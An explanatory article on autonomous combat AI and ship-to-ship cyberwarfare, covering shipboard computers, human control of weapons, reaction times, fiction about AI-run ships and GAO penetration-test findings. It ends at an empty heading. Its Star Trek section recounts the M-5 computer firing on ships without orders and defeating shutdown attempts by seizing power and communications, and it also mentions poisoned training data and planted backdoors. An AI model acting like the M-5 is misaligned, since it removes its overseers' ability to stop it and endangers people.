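# Autonomous combat AI on warships and the idea of AI-driven cyberwarfare between ships

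## What a warship's computers do and what an attack through them would mean

Autonomous combat AI on warships is software that finds targets, ranks them and fires weapons with little or no human direction. AI-driven cyberwarfare between ships is more speculative. During a fight, one ship's software would break into an enemy ship's computers, shut down or take over whatever it reached, and keep the enemy's software out of its own ship's computers. Fiction has long combined the two. Navies already have a limited form of automatic combat, since some shipboard defences can fire at an incoming missile with no further order from the crew. It is less clear whether one ship could fight another through its computers, because that depends on what those computers are and what they control.

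### The computers aboard

The combat management system, the software at the centre of a warship's fighting equipment, merges the ship's sensor data into one picture, ranks threats and assigns weapons. Asian Military Review's *Thinking Warships* describes it as running on a set of workstations in the combat information centre, the room from which officers direct a fight. Lockheed Martin, a manufacturer, lists the system's functions in *The Brains of a Ship* as collecting information about the surroundings, turning it into intelligence, presenting it so the commander can plan, and directing the weapons.

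The platform management system runs the ship's engines, electrical power, steering, pumps and damage control. Engineers call computers that control physical equipment operational technology (OT), to distinguish them from the office and communications computers they call IT. Mark Keyworth, a consultant at the engineering firm BMT, told European Security & Defence that nobody prioritised the cybersecurity of propulsion and turbines before the past decade, because those systems had no connection to anything else. They are now connected to other systems, and the brochure for Sperry Marine's *Integrated Platform Management System (IPMS)* advertises a product that sits on the ship's Ethernet network and exchanges data with the combat and navigation systems. These connections are convenient for a small crew, but they also give an intruder a way to move between systems. The naval officer and industry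 specialists whom European Security & Defence interviewed all put OT among the worst weak points aboard. In the magazine's example, a hacker gets in through a communication network, reaches the propulsion and leaves the ship unable to move. The example is a warning that isn't based on an actual incident, and most of the interviewees sell naval equipment or advice on protecting it.

Navigation equipment includes satellite receivers, a gyrocompass and an inertial system, which works out position by adding up the ship's own movements. Radios and data links connect the ship to the rest of the force. The best-known data link is Link 16, which NATO forces use to exchange tracks and orders. The National Research Council's *Network-Centric Naval Forces* (2000) explains that the US Navy's Cooperative Engagement Capability goes further by sharing the radar returns themselves, so a ship can launch at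 a target its own radar cannot detect. An attacker could, in principle, get in through any of these links. Eric Lambert, an industry adviser, told European Security & Defence that an adversary could exploit a flaw in one allied vessel's Link 16 connection to reach other vessels.

### From first detection to firing

A US course text for naval officers, the Federation of American Scientists' *Introduction* to naval weapons systems, follows one air contact through the whole process. A cruiser is about 300 nautical miles off a hostile coast at two in the morning. The tactical action officer, who is responsible for the weapons when the captain is absent, has the watch.

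A passive receiver first picks up a radar emission from the direction of the coast, compares it with a stored library of known radars and displays a bearing but no distance. Moments later, the long-range search radar detects a faint echo at the limit of its range, and the echo and bearing together give a position. Meanwhile, the receiver matches the emission to an attack aircraft that can carry anti-ship cruise missiles. Within minutes, a three-dimensional radar adds altitude, and successive positions give course and speed, so the ship has a track.

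The officer still does not know the aircraft's intention. As the aircraft nears launch range, its radar switches from sweeping the sea to tracking one target. Under the rules of engagement in force, the officer takes this as hostile intent and selects a surface-to-air missile. The fire-control computer predicts the intercept point, and the officer authorises the launch. The ship's sensors track both aircraft and missile while guidance commands correct the missile's course. A fuze sets off the warhead close to the aircraft, and the ship's radar then confirms that the aircraft is falling.

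Computers did most of the work in this account, but the officer judged intent, chose the weapon and gave the order. *Mapping Artificial Intelligence to the Naval Tactical Kill Chain* (Johnson, Green and colleagues, 2023) divides the same sequence into 28 functions under the headings find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. It notes that functions with riskier decisions often need a person, and that an interruption at any stage can break the chain. An attacker might therefore stop the cruiser from firing by corrupting its library of known radars or delaying the track by a minute, without seizing its missile launchers.

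### Cyberattack, electronic warfare and spoofing

A cyberattack makes a computer run or obey something its owner did not authorise, or destroys or blocks its data. European Security & Defence reports that in early 2024 the United States carried out a cyberattack on the MV Behshad, an alleged Iranian spy ship, to stop it from passing intelligence to the Houthi forces in Yemen. Few details are public, and the magazine does not report that the attackers were aboard another ship.

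Electronic warfare uses radio energy to jam, deceive or locate an opponent's sensors and communications, and it can do this without breaking into a computer. In the Falklands War of 1982, ships fired chaff, clouds of reflective strips that return a false radar echo, to draw attackers away. Whitely (2001), in *An Introduction to SSDS Concepts and Development*, says the war proved that chaff works. A missile that turns towards the cloud is working normally, steering towards a strong echo that its radar has found.

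Spoofing means sending false signals that a receiver accepts as true. False satellite-navigation signals will make a warship's plotted position wrong. According to European Security & Defence, the crew can usually cope because they can check the plot against the gyrocompass and inertial system. An uncrewed vessel has nobody aboard to notice the discrepancy, and its owner may have to retrieve it.

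The line between electronic warfare and cyberattack blurs once software acts on what the antenna receives. If an autopilot steers by a false position, the spoofer is in effect steering the ship, although no foreign code runs aboard. If an uncrewed boat follows a forged command sent over its control link, that is a cyberattack carried out by radio. Sources draw the line differently. *The Future Of Maritime Interactions In The Age of AI* classes both the injection of false signals and intrusion into command software as electronic attacks on drones, while European Security & Defence treats electronic warfare as one more surface for cyberattack. One practical test is whether the effect lasts after the transmission stops. Jamming ends with the signal and a spoofed receiver can generally recover its true position, but malicious code stays until somebody finds it.

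### Who gives the order to fire

A system has a human in the loop if a person must approve each engagement, on the loop if a person can watch an engagement and stop it, and out of the loop if nobody takes part once the system is active.

On a ship, these three are often settings of the same machine. Whitely writes about the Ship Self-Defense System, which protects US ships that lack Aegis, the larger combat system on American cruisers and destroyers. Its operators enter what the Navy calls doctrine in advance, setting the conditions under which the system will propose an engagement and wait, and those under which it will fire. In a scenario that Whitely adapts from a planning document, officers aboard three amphibious ships enter their doctrine earlier in the evening. When cruise missiles arrive, the ships begin in semi-automatic mode and finish in full automatic. One of the ships is outside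 the data-link network and survives because its system launches a missile automatically. A US military specification, *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, describes the same arrangement, in which people insert doctrine by hand to adjust and select the system's automatic reactions. People still exercise judgement, but they may do some of it hours before the system fires.

Doctrine of this kind is a fixed rule. An invented example is to engage any track that approaches above a set speed, inside a set distance, and gives no friendly identification. An officer can read the rule, argue with it and predict its results. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Naval Capability Development* (Ljulj, Štambuk and Slapničar, 2026) defines machine learning as the use of statistical techniques to recognise patterns in data without explicit programming. A learned model's criterion comes instead from training on examples,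 and it takes the form of a mass of numbers that no watch officer could check by reading.

The same warships now use both fixed rules and learned models. *The shield of the fleet* (Watermolen, 2025), an article from a US Navy engineering centre, reports that machine learning helps Aegis radars separate small drones and other threats from background noise, while operators select the weapon and conventional calculations supply the intercept point. A fixed rule goes wrong in cases its writer did not foresee, whereas a learned model can go wrong because of something in its training data, possibly put there by an enemy. Lambert, in European Security & Defence, gives the example of a radar that fails to recognise certain targets after somebody has poisoned the data. Press accounts call all of it AI, so a claim about "AI aboard warships" is hard to interpret without knowing which kind is meant and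 which step it performs.

### Why navies automate

The case for automatic defence rests mainly on geometry. Radar waves travel in nearly straight lines and the sea curves away beneath them, so a missile flying low enough stays hidden until it is close. From a height h above a sphere of radius R, the line of sight touches the surface at a distance of about √(2Rh). The atmosphere bends radar waves slightly, and engineers allow for this by pretending that the Earth is a third larger than it is. The US Navy's standard reference, the Naval Air Warfare Center Weapons Division's *Electronic Warfare and Radar Systems Engineering Handbook* (1997), uses that convention in a chapter that RF Cafe's *Radar Horizon / Line of Sight* reproduces. With heights in metres and the answer in kilometres, and with one term for the radar and one for the missile, the formula becomes:

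distance ≈ 4.12 × (√h₁ + √h₂)

A missile flying 5 metres above the water comes over the horizon of a radar mounted at 20 metres when it is about 27.6 kilometres away. It covers that distance in 92 seconds at 300 metres a second, a little under the speed of sound, and in 31 seconds at 900 metres a second.

| Radar height | Missile height | Distance at first detection | Warning at 300 m/s | Warning at 900 m/s |
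|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 5 m | 27.6 km | 92 s | 31 s |
| 40 m | 5 m | 35.3 km | 118 s | 39 s |
| 20 m | 2 m | 24.3 km | 81 s | 27 s |

Doubling the height of the radar, which would be difficult to design into a ship, adds eight seconds of warning against the fast missile. The figures also assume that the radar detects the missile at the first possible instant. Whitely notes that echoes from the land and unusual propagation conditions make detection harder near a coast, although some atmospheric conditions can carry radar beyond the usual horizon.

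Not all of the 31 seconds is available for thinking. In one example, Boord and Hoffman's *Missile Defense Problem* uses a reaction time of 10 seconds between detection and launch. In that time the fast missile covers 9 kilometres. If the ship then launches an interceptor that also averages 900 metres a second, the two meet about 9 kilometres out, 20 seconds after detection, and there may just be time for another shot if the interceptor misses. If the crew takes 20 seconds to react, the interceptor meets the missile less than 5 kilometres out, about five seconds before it would hit the ship. At 30 seconds the missile is some 600 metres away, and the ship has only its last-ditch gun, such as the radar-directed Phalanx, if that has not already fired.

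Experience in the Red Sea fits this arithmetic, though some of the threats there were different. The crew of the destroyer USS Carney faced anti-ship ballistic missiles from Yemen, which descend from a great height, so the radar horizon does not limit the warning. Nieberg (2024) reported in *USS Carney had ‘seconds’ to respond to anti-ship ballistic missiles* that Commander Jeremy Robertson of the Carney said the whole process took "anywhere from nine to 20 seconds". The crew had to establish that the missile was inbound and within range of their weapons, and clear the deck of people. CBS News reported that sailors on the USS Mason also often had only seconds to decide whether to engage and with what.

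Whitely calls reaction time the critical driver in defending a ship against the most advanced threats, and Ousborne, in an older article from the same laboratory, considers more automation of sensors, weapons and fire control essential to shortening it. A ship can also gain time by using the radar of a better-placed ship or aircraft to detect threats beyond its own horizon, but its defence then depends on a data link that an enemy may jam or break into.

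### Four claims that need separate evidence

The argument that ships need automation because they have only seconds to react is strong for shooting down missiles. It does not apply to breaking into computers, because an attacker may need hours or months to prepare and has no signal as simple as a radar echo to show whether the attempt has worked. The idea of warships that fight through their computers contains four claims, and any of them could be true while the next is false.

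- **One ship can reach another's computers.** This requires a path, such as a radio link that accepts outside data or code that somebody planted earlier. Alain Deturche of Thales, the French defence manufacturer, described the planted kind to European Security & Defence: an attacker hacks a subcontractor and hides code in a radar or control system, ready to activate on a specific command. In that case most of the work happened ashore, and the enemy ship might do no more than send the signal.
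- **It can do so within the time of a battle.** A missile exchange may last a minute, a stand-off between two fleets several weeks. An intrusion that takes three days is worthless in the exchange and possibly decisive in the stand-off, so any claim of speed has to say which kind of fight it means.
- **Software can do it without people.** Human specialists might break into a ship with tools that they prepared over months. That would establish that the ship is vulnerable and leave open whether a program could find its own way through an unfamiliar network, cut off from its makers, while the defenders respond.
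- **The same software should be trusted with weapons.** Skill at entering networks is no evidence of skill at telling an airliner from an attack aircraft. Nor would good results at both settle the matter, because whether a machine may make that decision is also a question of law and of who answers for a mistake.

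## How fiction imagines ships that fight through their computers

Television episodes, video games and novels about warships breaking into each other's computers work as thought experiments. The writers assume certain things about the ships, the machines and the people in charge, and the plot follows from them. A story can therefore show what would have to be true for such an attack to work, but it cannot show that the attack is possible, because the writer decides whether it succeeds. Some of the assumptions are reasonable, while others are there only so that the plot can be resolved within an hour-long episode.

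### Four stories

BioWare's 2010 video game *Mass Effect 2* comes closest to showing software defend a ship against an enemy's software. The player commands the Normandy, a starship whose onboard AI is called EDI, short for Enhanced Defense Intelligence. Gamicus, a games wiki, describes EDI as the ship's information source and cyberwarfare defence. At first EDI lacks full access to the ship and is under restrictions that Giant Bomb's *EDI* calls behavioural blocks. The enemy are the Collectors, servants of a race of ancient machines called the Reapers. The crew installs a captured Reaper identification device that should make the Normandy pass as friendly, but a virus hidden in it disables the engines and broadcasts the ship's position. The Collectors board the ship and carry off the crew. Joker, the pilot, escapes them, lifts EDI's restrictions and gives it control of the whole ship, and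 EDI gets the Normandy away.

In the 2003 miniseries that opened the remake of *Battlestar Galactica*, the Cylons, robots that humans built, return after a 40-year armistice and kill almost everyone in a nuclear attack. Malware in the military network has already left most of the human fleet unable to fight. A Cylon agent who looks like a human woman planted it after seducing the scientist Gaius Baltar and getting his access codes on the pretext of a contract bid. The Galactica, an old warship about to become a museum, survives because its computers were never networked. In the 2005 episode "Scattered", the crew breaks the rule against networking them.

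Star Trek's "The Ultimate Computer", first broadcast in March 1968, takes place during war games, with no enemy involved. As *Star Trek Re-Watch* (2010) recounts, Starfleet orders the Enterprise to put ashore all but a skeleton crew so that a new computer, the M-5, can run the whole ship. The M-5 wins its first drill, then destroys an unmanned freighter without orders. When four friendly ships arrive for the next drill, it fires on them at full power, killing 53 people aboard one and the entire crew of another.

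In *Ghost Fleet* (2015), a novel by the political scientist P. W. Singer and August Cole, China attacks the United States in the Pacific with Russian help. Infected microchips have reached American weapons through the supply chain, a virus has entered the Defense Intelligence Agency, and anti-satellite weapons knock out navigation and communications. The United States loses Hawaii and nearly all of its Pacific Fleet, and falls back on old ships from its reserve, the "ghost fleet" of the title. Most of the hackers are people, so the novel is much more relevant to whether an enemy could disable a navy through its computers than to whether software could do so alone.

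### How the attacker gets in

The Cylons, the Collectors and the Chinese planners of *Ghost Fleet* all gain access to enemy ships' computers before the shooting starts. In the *Galactica* miniseries, a squadron of the newest human fighters loses power within seconds as Cylon fighters approach, because the Cylons had seduced Baltar and planted their code long before the battle. In *Ghost Fleet*, the preparation happens at a chip factory, a route close to the Thales executive's example of code planted through a subcontractor. Neither story needs a program that can break into an unfamiliar ship during a fight.

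The virus in *Mass Effect 2* differs only in that the victims carry it aboard themselves, because they need the device to reach the enemy's base. The setup is less convincing about who is on the ship. A contributor to TV Tropes, a wiki of storytelling conventions, complains that the player's squad leaves the Normandy during the installation only so that the Collectors can kidnap everyone else. The squad's absence also matters to the argument, because with the fighters gone and the crew captured, the only choice left is between unleashing the AI and losing the ship. A ship with a normal crew, or an engineer who first tested the device on an isolated computer, would have had other options.

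In the Battlestar Galactica episode "Scattered", the crew has to finish a calculation before the Cylons break into the ship's computers. According to Battlestar Wiki, Lieutenant Gaeta forgot to send the Galactica's updated emergency jump coordinates to the other ships, so the Galactica and the rest of the fleet jumped to different places. To find the fleet, the Galactica has to return to where it started, take fixes on the stars and calculate where the other ships went. According to the wiki, this calculation takes 12 hours on separate computers and 10 minutes on linked ones, and the Cylon ship in orbit would destroy the Galactica well within 12 hours. Gaeta links the computers for faster-than-light travel, navigation, damage control and fire control, and protects them with five stages of software firewalls. The Cylons break through the last firewall as he disconnects the computers.

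The episode presents the trade-off very well. The crew accepts ten minutes of exposure to make a calculation 72 times faster, and because the numbers are explicit, a viewer can argue with the decision. Its depiction of breaking into a computer is poor, however. Cables between four machines inside a hull do not create a path from another ship, and the episode never makes clear what aboard the Galactica receives the Cylons' signal. The barriers also fall one after another on a display, which lets the crew and the audience see how much time remains. Real defenders are unlikely to have such a display. An intruder may be stuck at the first barrier for a week or pass all five before anyone notices.

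The aftermath is more convincing. The virus stays aboard after Gaeta unplugs the network, and in the next episode it shuts down the ship's power. Gaeta appears to have purged it, but several episodes later he finds it still active and causing a series of malfunctions, one of which drains the oxygen from a firing range with three pilots inside. By then the Cylons are nearly ready to use it to take full control of the ship.

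### Why the machine is fast enough, and how it knows the other ship

Fictional AIs win at battle speed mainly because writers make them think quickly. According to the encyclopaedia in the *Mass Effect* games, reproduced on the Mass Effect Wiki, a one-year-old AI can observe, consider and react hundreds of times faster than its creators. Dr Daystrom, the inventor of the M-5, gets a similar result by copying patterns from his own brain into its circuits, in effect producing a human mind that runs at a computer's speed.

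Quick thinking would help an attacker, but it would not remove the other delays. Suppose a program needs to learn how an enemy's cooling pump behaves, and the pump's controller reports once a second. A program that thinks 300 times faster than a person still gets only one report a second. It can make better use of each report and try many targets at once, which may be a large advantage, but its speed still depends partly on the target.

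Understanding the target's computers is the harder problem. Software that has never encountered an enemy ship's computers would have to work out what they run, what commands they accept and what those commands do. These writers all avoid this problem by giving the attacker some prior connection to the target. According to Giant Bomb, EDI's builders used remains of Sovereign, a Reaper, and this shared technology could explain how EDI understands enemy systems. The Cylon agent in *Galactica* has Baltar's codes. The attackers in *Ghost Fleet* rely on infected components already inside the weapons. The M-5 needs no such knowledge because it controls only its own ship and attacks others with ordinary weapons.

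In a later *Galactica* episode from 2005, "Flight of the Phoenix", software disables an entire attacking force. Hundreds of Cylon fighters gather to trigger the virus left over from "Scattered". Commander Adama asks for help from Sharon, a captive Cylon in human form. She pushes a fibre-optic cable into her own hand, helps to delete the virus and transmits one of her own to the attackers. Their fighters drift, and the human pilots destroy them. Sharon can do this because she is a Cylon, built to the same standards as the enemy. Ronald D. Moore, the executive producer, said in his commentary that he came up with the idea because he wanted something other than an ordinary space battle, and that the cable began as a joke in the writers' room. That origin is relevant to any claim that the episode showed foresight.

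The fictional attacks depend almost entirely on a salvaged machine, a spy, a defector or a compromised supplier, any of which a real navy might have or lack. None of these plots depends on an AI that encounters an unfamiliar ship, learns its systems from scratch and takes control of them before gunfire settles the battle.

### Who gives the machine control

Starfleet gives the M-5 control openly, in peacetime, as a test. It has some grounds for doubt. *Star Trek 2.24*, a blogger's account of the episode, highlights Daystrom's admission that the M-1 to M-4 were "not entirely successful". The first drill goes so well that Commodore Wesley calls Captain Kirk "Captain Dunsel", after the academy slang for a part that serves no useful purpose. The drill raises confidence in the M-5 but does not test the behaviour that kills people a few hours later.

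Accounts differ on whether the M-5 mistakes the war games for a real attack. *Star Trek 2.24* describes it as treating the simulated attack as real. In *Episode Review of Star Trek*, Wesley signals the start of the games, and the M-5 signals back as if it knows that this is a game, then attacks with full phasers. If the M-5 mistook the drill for a war, better sensors or an unmistakable exercise signal might have saved the crews, but no extra information would have helped if it knew and fired anyway. The M-5 also went out of its way to attack the unmanned freighter when no drill was in progress, which is some evidence against a simple mistake.

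The episode explains that Daystrom's mind was unstable and that he passed the instability on to the M-5. *Star Trek (1966-69)*, a chapter of a university web project, stresses this but also reads the story as one about work, in which Kirk fears being replaced, like the characters in *Desk Set*, a 1957 film about an office computer. This reading seems right, because much of the script concerns a man who is about to lose his job, and he keeps it because the M-5 turns violent. A version in which the computer did the job safely and Kirk retired would have been just as technically possible, but much less satisfying to watch.

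Joker, one frightened man in an emergency, gives EDI control. No one with public authority is involved, and he cannot consult his captain, who is away. The game guide Fextralife names the organisation Cerberus as EDI's creator, and AI is technically illegal in the setting. According to Gamicus, EDI keeps the control Joker gave it and is usually content to advise the people who fly the ship. But Joker cannot check beforehand how EDI will behave. He would have made the same choice if the blocks had been restraining an M-5, and he turns out to be right only because the writers made EDI trustworthy.

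*Galactica* and *Ghost Fleet* are less about handing over command. In *Galactica*, Colonel Tigh links the ship's computers while Adama lies wounded, against Adama's standing order, but people still fire the guns. In *Ghost Fleet*, the Americans unknowingly hand over access when they buy weapons with infected chips.

### What the remedies cost

**Disconnection** is the most successful defence in these stories, but *Galactica* also shows its drawbacks. Battlestar Wiki mentions that Laura Roslin, then the education secretary, asks Adama to allow a network of teaching computers for the museum that his ship is about to become, and he refuses. He seems merely stubborn until the attack, when the lack of a network saves everyone aboard. In "Scattered" it nearly kills them, because the separate computers would take 12 hours over a calculation the crew needs sooner. The crew networks them for ten minutes,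 which leaves an infection that lasts for several episodes. When Gaeta finally removes it, he has to wipe the ship's computers. Early drafts of the script dwelt on what that would destroy, including all the surviving records of human civilisation. The writers dropped the idea as too geeky to move an audience, although recovery is a large part of the burden a cyberattack places on its victim.

Isolating a ship's computers, as the Galactica does, suits fights slow enough for people to coordinate by hand. A real warship would give up more than the Galactica does. It would lose the radar data it shares with other ships, and a crew passing messages by telephone would struggle to respond in the half-minute that a fast missile allows.

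The old ships in *Ghost Fleet* are a variant of the same remedy. They are useful because they were built before the compromised parts, and the American government also starts recycling old microchips. A country can do this only if it has kept its old ships and accepts weaker equipment. In the novel, the reserve fleet wins with help from railguns, a private raid on a Chinese space station, and the hacker group Anonymous, which cripples China's ability to wage cyberwar.

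The restrictions on EDI, the Normandy's AI, protect the crew from it but leave them exposed to the Collectors. TV Tropes calls EDI a "shackled" intelligence. The fear behind the shackles is that an AI in the game can take control of any computers that share a network with it, which is why laboratories keep theirs physically isolated in remote places. An AI cannot be transmitted over a network, because it cannot exist apart from its special hardware, so EDI is dangerous mostly to the ship that carries it. By the time Joker removes the restrictions, he has lost nearly everyone they were meant to protect. The scene believably shows how such limits fail when somebody under pressure lifts them for a good reason and nobody restores them after the emergency.

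**A human override** works least well. Kirk orders the M-5 offline but finds a force field around it. Ensign Harper tries to disconnect its power and dies when the M-5 draws a new supply directly from the engines. Spock and the chief engineer, Scott, prepare a bypass, but it has no effect because the M-5 has already rerouted the controls. The crew can't warn the other ships because the M-5 has shut off communications. These attempts fail because the switch, the power supply and the radio depend on the machine the crew wants to stop.

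Kirk ends the attack by persuading the M-5 that it has committed murder and deserves to die. It shuts itself down, which cripples the Enterprise just as Wesley, who thinks Kirk ordered the killing, gets permission to destroy the ship. Kirk leaves the shields down and hopes Wesley will understand, which he does at the last moment. This would not work as a safety mechanism, because it depends on the computer having a conscience and the commodore guessing correctly. The episode is more useful as a warning that an override must work through equipment the system cannot reach, and that other ships may be unable to tell whether a captain or a computer is firing at them.

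### Fiction as a planning tool

Singer and Cole said they wrote *Ghost Fleet* to explore how new technology might shape a future war, and the book has more than 400 endnotes. American military leaders recommended it to their troops, and Admiral James Stavridis called it "a startling blueprint for the wars of the future". Singer and Cole use the term "useful fiction" for a story based on research and written so that officials will absorb something they might skim in a report. Singer has since founded a company of that name.

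Governments have taken up the practice. In 2019 the French defence ministry announced Red Team Défense, which brought in science fiction writers to imagine threats France might face between 2030 and 2060. Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) published *Stories from Tomorrow* in 2023, a collection it commissioned from Singer and Cole. The US Naval Institute and the Center for International Maritime Security have run short-story contests on future naval warfare.

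Writing a story can reveal questions that a navy ought to be able to answer but can't. A technical report can just list a vulnerability, but a story has to follow someone through the day it matters, so its author must decide who notices the fault, what that person believes is happening, whom they can still call and what they try first. The scenario need not be likely to be useful. "Scattered" gets much of its computing wrong but would still make a decent exercise for officers: the network is off, the calculation will take 12 hours, the enemy will not wait, and the captain who banned networking is unconscious.

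As well as commissioning stories, the Royal Navy has used a term familiar from science fiction for its own plans. IBTimes UK's *Cyberwarfare* previewed Information Warrior 17, a Navy exercise held over about two weeks in March and April 2017. It was to test how warships, submarines and Royal Marines coped with cyberattacks, and how well they could use AI themselves, including for weapons targeting. The Navy also said it wanted to develop a "Ship's 'Mind' at the centre of its warships", which would allow "fast, complex decisions to be made automatically". In Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, vastly intelligent Minds run starships, though the resemblance may be a coincidence. The Navy's aspiration was fairly vague, and it did not explain which decisions the Mind would take or who could overrule it.

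In its publicity for the same exercise, the Navy warned that a successful cyberattack on a ship's combat, communications, power and propulsion systems would leave it useless. A Mind that could coordinate all of those systems quickly would greatly help a small crew, but it would also be the most valuable target aboard for an intruder. Adama's objection to networks and Kirk's difficulty with the off switch both apply to it. An engineer could have raised both points without these stories, but the stories make them memorable.

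These stories are hard to forget, which is also a problem. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed that adding detail to an event can make it seem more likely even though it makes the event less likely. They asked one group of professional forecasters for the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in the following year. Another group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would then break off relations. The second group gave the higher figure, even though every case in which both events happen is also a case in which relations are broken off.

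*Ghost Fleet* is exposed to this error. Its opening attack needs the infected chips to work, the satellites to fail and a new method of tracking nuclear submarines to succeed, all in the same war. If each had an even chance, independently of the others, the chance of all three would be one in eight. These odds are invented, and a country able to do one of these things might well be better placed to do the rest, which would raise the figure. An endnote can show that a technology exists or is being developed. The book's four hundred endnotes make the attack seem more likely to the reader, but they are little evidence that everything would work at once.

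At least one prominent reader took *Ghost Fleet* too literally. In September 2017 Prabowo Subianto, then Indonesia's opposition leader and later its president, told a party meeting that his country might fall apart by 2030, citing the novel as though it were an academic study. The book mentions Indonesia's collapse only in passing. His speech shows how easily an invented detail can be repeated as fact when someone finds it useful. But he had his own reasons to sound the alarm, and one speech does not prove that useful fiction misleads defence planners, who presumably know that they are reading a novel.

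Planners can guard against this by asking for separate evidence for each of a story's assumptions before they act on it. With *Ghost Fleet*, they might begin with the chips, since engineers can test whether someone can get hostile code or hardware into a warship.

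## Ways into a warship's computers and what test attacks found

Although no cable connects a warship at sea to its enemy, the ship still receives orders, radar tracks, software updates, spare parts and visitors. The Pentagon's test office regards any exchange of information as a possible way in, according to *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress. The report describes an intrusion as a sequence in which the attacker studies the target, gets in where that is easiest, works towards the equipment that matters and may then wait for a good moment to do damage. Most of this is preparation, so the routes into a warship differ mainly in how much an attacker must learn beforehand and in whether an enemy ship could still use them once a fight had begun.

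### Links and receivers

Satellite links connect a ship to headquarters, supply depots and the crew's families. An attacker would normally start ashore, in an office network with trusted access to the ship, and would need to know how that network connects to the ship and what separates the ship's email from its weapons. That separation may be poor. GAO found that logistics and personnel systems sometimes shared networks with weapon systems, and many officials it interviewed thought this put the weapons at risk. An enemy ship would gain little from being close by, because the weak spots are on land. A team in an office could carry out the same attack at any time, including during a battle.

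An attacker may be able to paralyse a warship without reaching the ship itself. A source told European Security & Defence that a recent analysis of an important ship in a major navy had found a way to do this through its water supply chain alone. The magazine does not name the ship or the analysts.

A tactical data link such as Link 16 reaches the ship directly by radio, so an enemy vessel may well be in range. But these links are encrypted, and a receiver discards messages from anyone without the current keys. An attacker would have to steal keys, capture a working terminal or get into an allied ship already on the network. The attacker would also have to know the message formats well enough to harm the receiving computer, which is harder than adding a false track to its display. Captain Thomas, who helps to coordinate the French Navy's cybersecurity, told European Security & Defence that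 an attack on one ship could spoil the data it passes to other forces or spread malware to them. An attacker would therefore naturally target the least protected member of a force, which may be an uncrewed vessel. Eric Lambert, the industry adviser, warned that a hacker who took over such a vessel could use it to damage the ship that launched it.

Radio and radar receivers are the route that best fits the idea of one ship hacking another. A receiver has to take in whatever signals reach its antenna, and software interprets them. If that software has a flaw, a carefully shaped transmission might make it fail or, worse, run the sender's instructions. The attacker needs detailed knowledge of the software, which probably means stealing its design or taking apart a captured receiver. After that, another ship could send the transmission, perhaps in only seconds.

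Some official evidence that such attacks work comes from the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), which oversees realistic testing of American weapons. In *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)*, which covers the 2023 fiscal year, DOT&E reported that relatively simple cyberattacks carried by radio had "caused critical mission disruptions" that year. It included ships among the platforms whose internal data connections and control systems such attacks threaten. A year earlier, DOT&E had called radio-borne and other unconventional cyber threats "new and serious".

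The evidence is weaker than it sounds because DOT&E did not disclose which systems failed, how far away the transmitter was or what the testers knew in advance. Some of the disruption may also have been staged. For the equipment that identifies friendly aircraft, the testers built tools to safely insert the effects of an attack into aircraft flying in exercises. This is a sensible way to find out how a crew copes when its equipment malfunctions, but it does not test whether the hostile signal would get through.

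### Suppliers, maintenance equipment and people

Axel Durbec of Exail, a French maker of marine drones and navigation equipment, told European Security & Defence about cases in which attackers had tampered with systems at the production site. The malware gave them remote access once the customer's navy had put the system into service. An attacker who uses this route must know, possibly years ahead, which part will go into which ship, and the code has to survive inspections, updates and refits. But if it does, it is already aboard when the battle starts and, as in the Thales example, an enemy ship might only have to trigger it. A tampered software update works similarly, but it arrives sooner and may go to many ships at once.

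Some of the knowledge needed for this has already leaked. Defense Daily's *Navy Releases Report Detailing Widespread Data Losses To Cyber Attacks* describes how the US Navy's weak precautions helped competitors steal critical data over several years.

A computer cut off from every network can still be infected through equipment that technicians bring to it. GAO gives USB devices and compact discs as examples, and a maintenance laptop that goes from ship to ship would pose the same problem. The attacker has to know which machine the technician will connect to and which version of the software it runs, so nobody could carry out such an attack from another ship in the middle of a fight.

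Someone aboard can spare an attacker most of the research. The Defense Department calls a person with a login and physical access an insider, and a person with physical access but no authorisation, such as a visitor touring a Navy ship, a near-sider. One system in the tests that GAO reviewed kept out remote users satisfactorily, but not insiders or near-siders. An enemy captain a few miles away is a remote user, the only kind of attacker this system stopped. A bribed sailor could act during a battle, but that would be sabotage arranged in advance, with little for the enemy ship's software to do.

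### The tests of 2012 to 2017

GAO relied on reports from military test teams that had attacked weapon systems in the later stages of development between 2012 and 2017, and on interviews with testers and officials from nine acquisition programmes. Nearly all the major programmes that went through operational testing in those years had mission-critical vulnerabilities, flaws that could stop the system from doing its job. The programmes included ships, aircraft, vehicles, radios and satellites. GAO withheld their names, so outsiders cannot tell whether a particular example came from a ship.

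In the best-known case, a team of two got into a system within an hour and had full control within a day. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. Several teams found commercial software that still had its default password, which they looked up on the internet. One team could watch the operators' screens live and interfere with the system while it was in use, and another made a message appear that told users to insert two quarters to continue. On some systems, a simple scan, one of the most basic steps in an attack, caused parts to shut down.

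A test official told GAO that the time it takes to break into a system is not a useful measure, because a determined adversary could spend months or years trying. That is fair when judging whether a system is secure, but time matters a great deal in a fight between ships, where an attack that takes a day is useful only in a long stand-off.

Officials from one programme complained that testers received more information and access than an enemy would have. Test organisations and the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence service, dismissed the complaint. They said that real attackers do not face a tester's limits on time and money, and that the extra access helps a short test imitate a more capable opponent. This is a good answer if the opponent is a state that has spied on the programme for years, but less so if the attacker is software aboard an enemy ship that has never encountered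 the target.

Operators often failed to notice the test attacks. One test team worked undetected for several weeks, and another went unnoticed despite being deliberately "noisy". One system's intrusion alarm detected the testers, but operators ignored it because it was always red. When a team rebooted another system to imitate an attack, the operators did not suspect one because unexplained crashes were normal. In another test, operators needed outside help to restore their system, help that a ship in battle might not be able to get.

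The tests probably missed a good deal. Most lasted from a few days to a few weeks, and one team had only 41 hours. The teams looked for the easiest way in and did not try to list every flaw. They generally imitated attackers of low to moderate skill. They left out counterfeit parts and mostly left out industrial control systems, a kind of OT. DOT&E's *Cyber Assessments*, covering fiscal year 2019, warned of a widening gap between the Pentagon's test teams and foreign states' hackers.

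These systems were unfinished, and the programmes still had time to repair them before they entered service but did not always do so. One programme had corrected only 1 of the 20 vulnerabilities found in an earlier assessment, and the next test team used the same flaws to take control of the system.

### Tests on named ships

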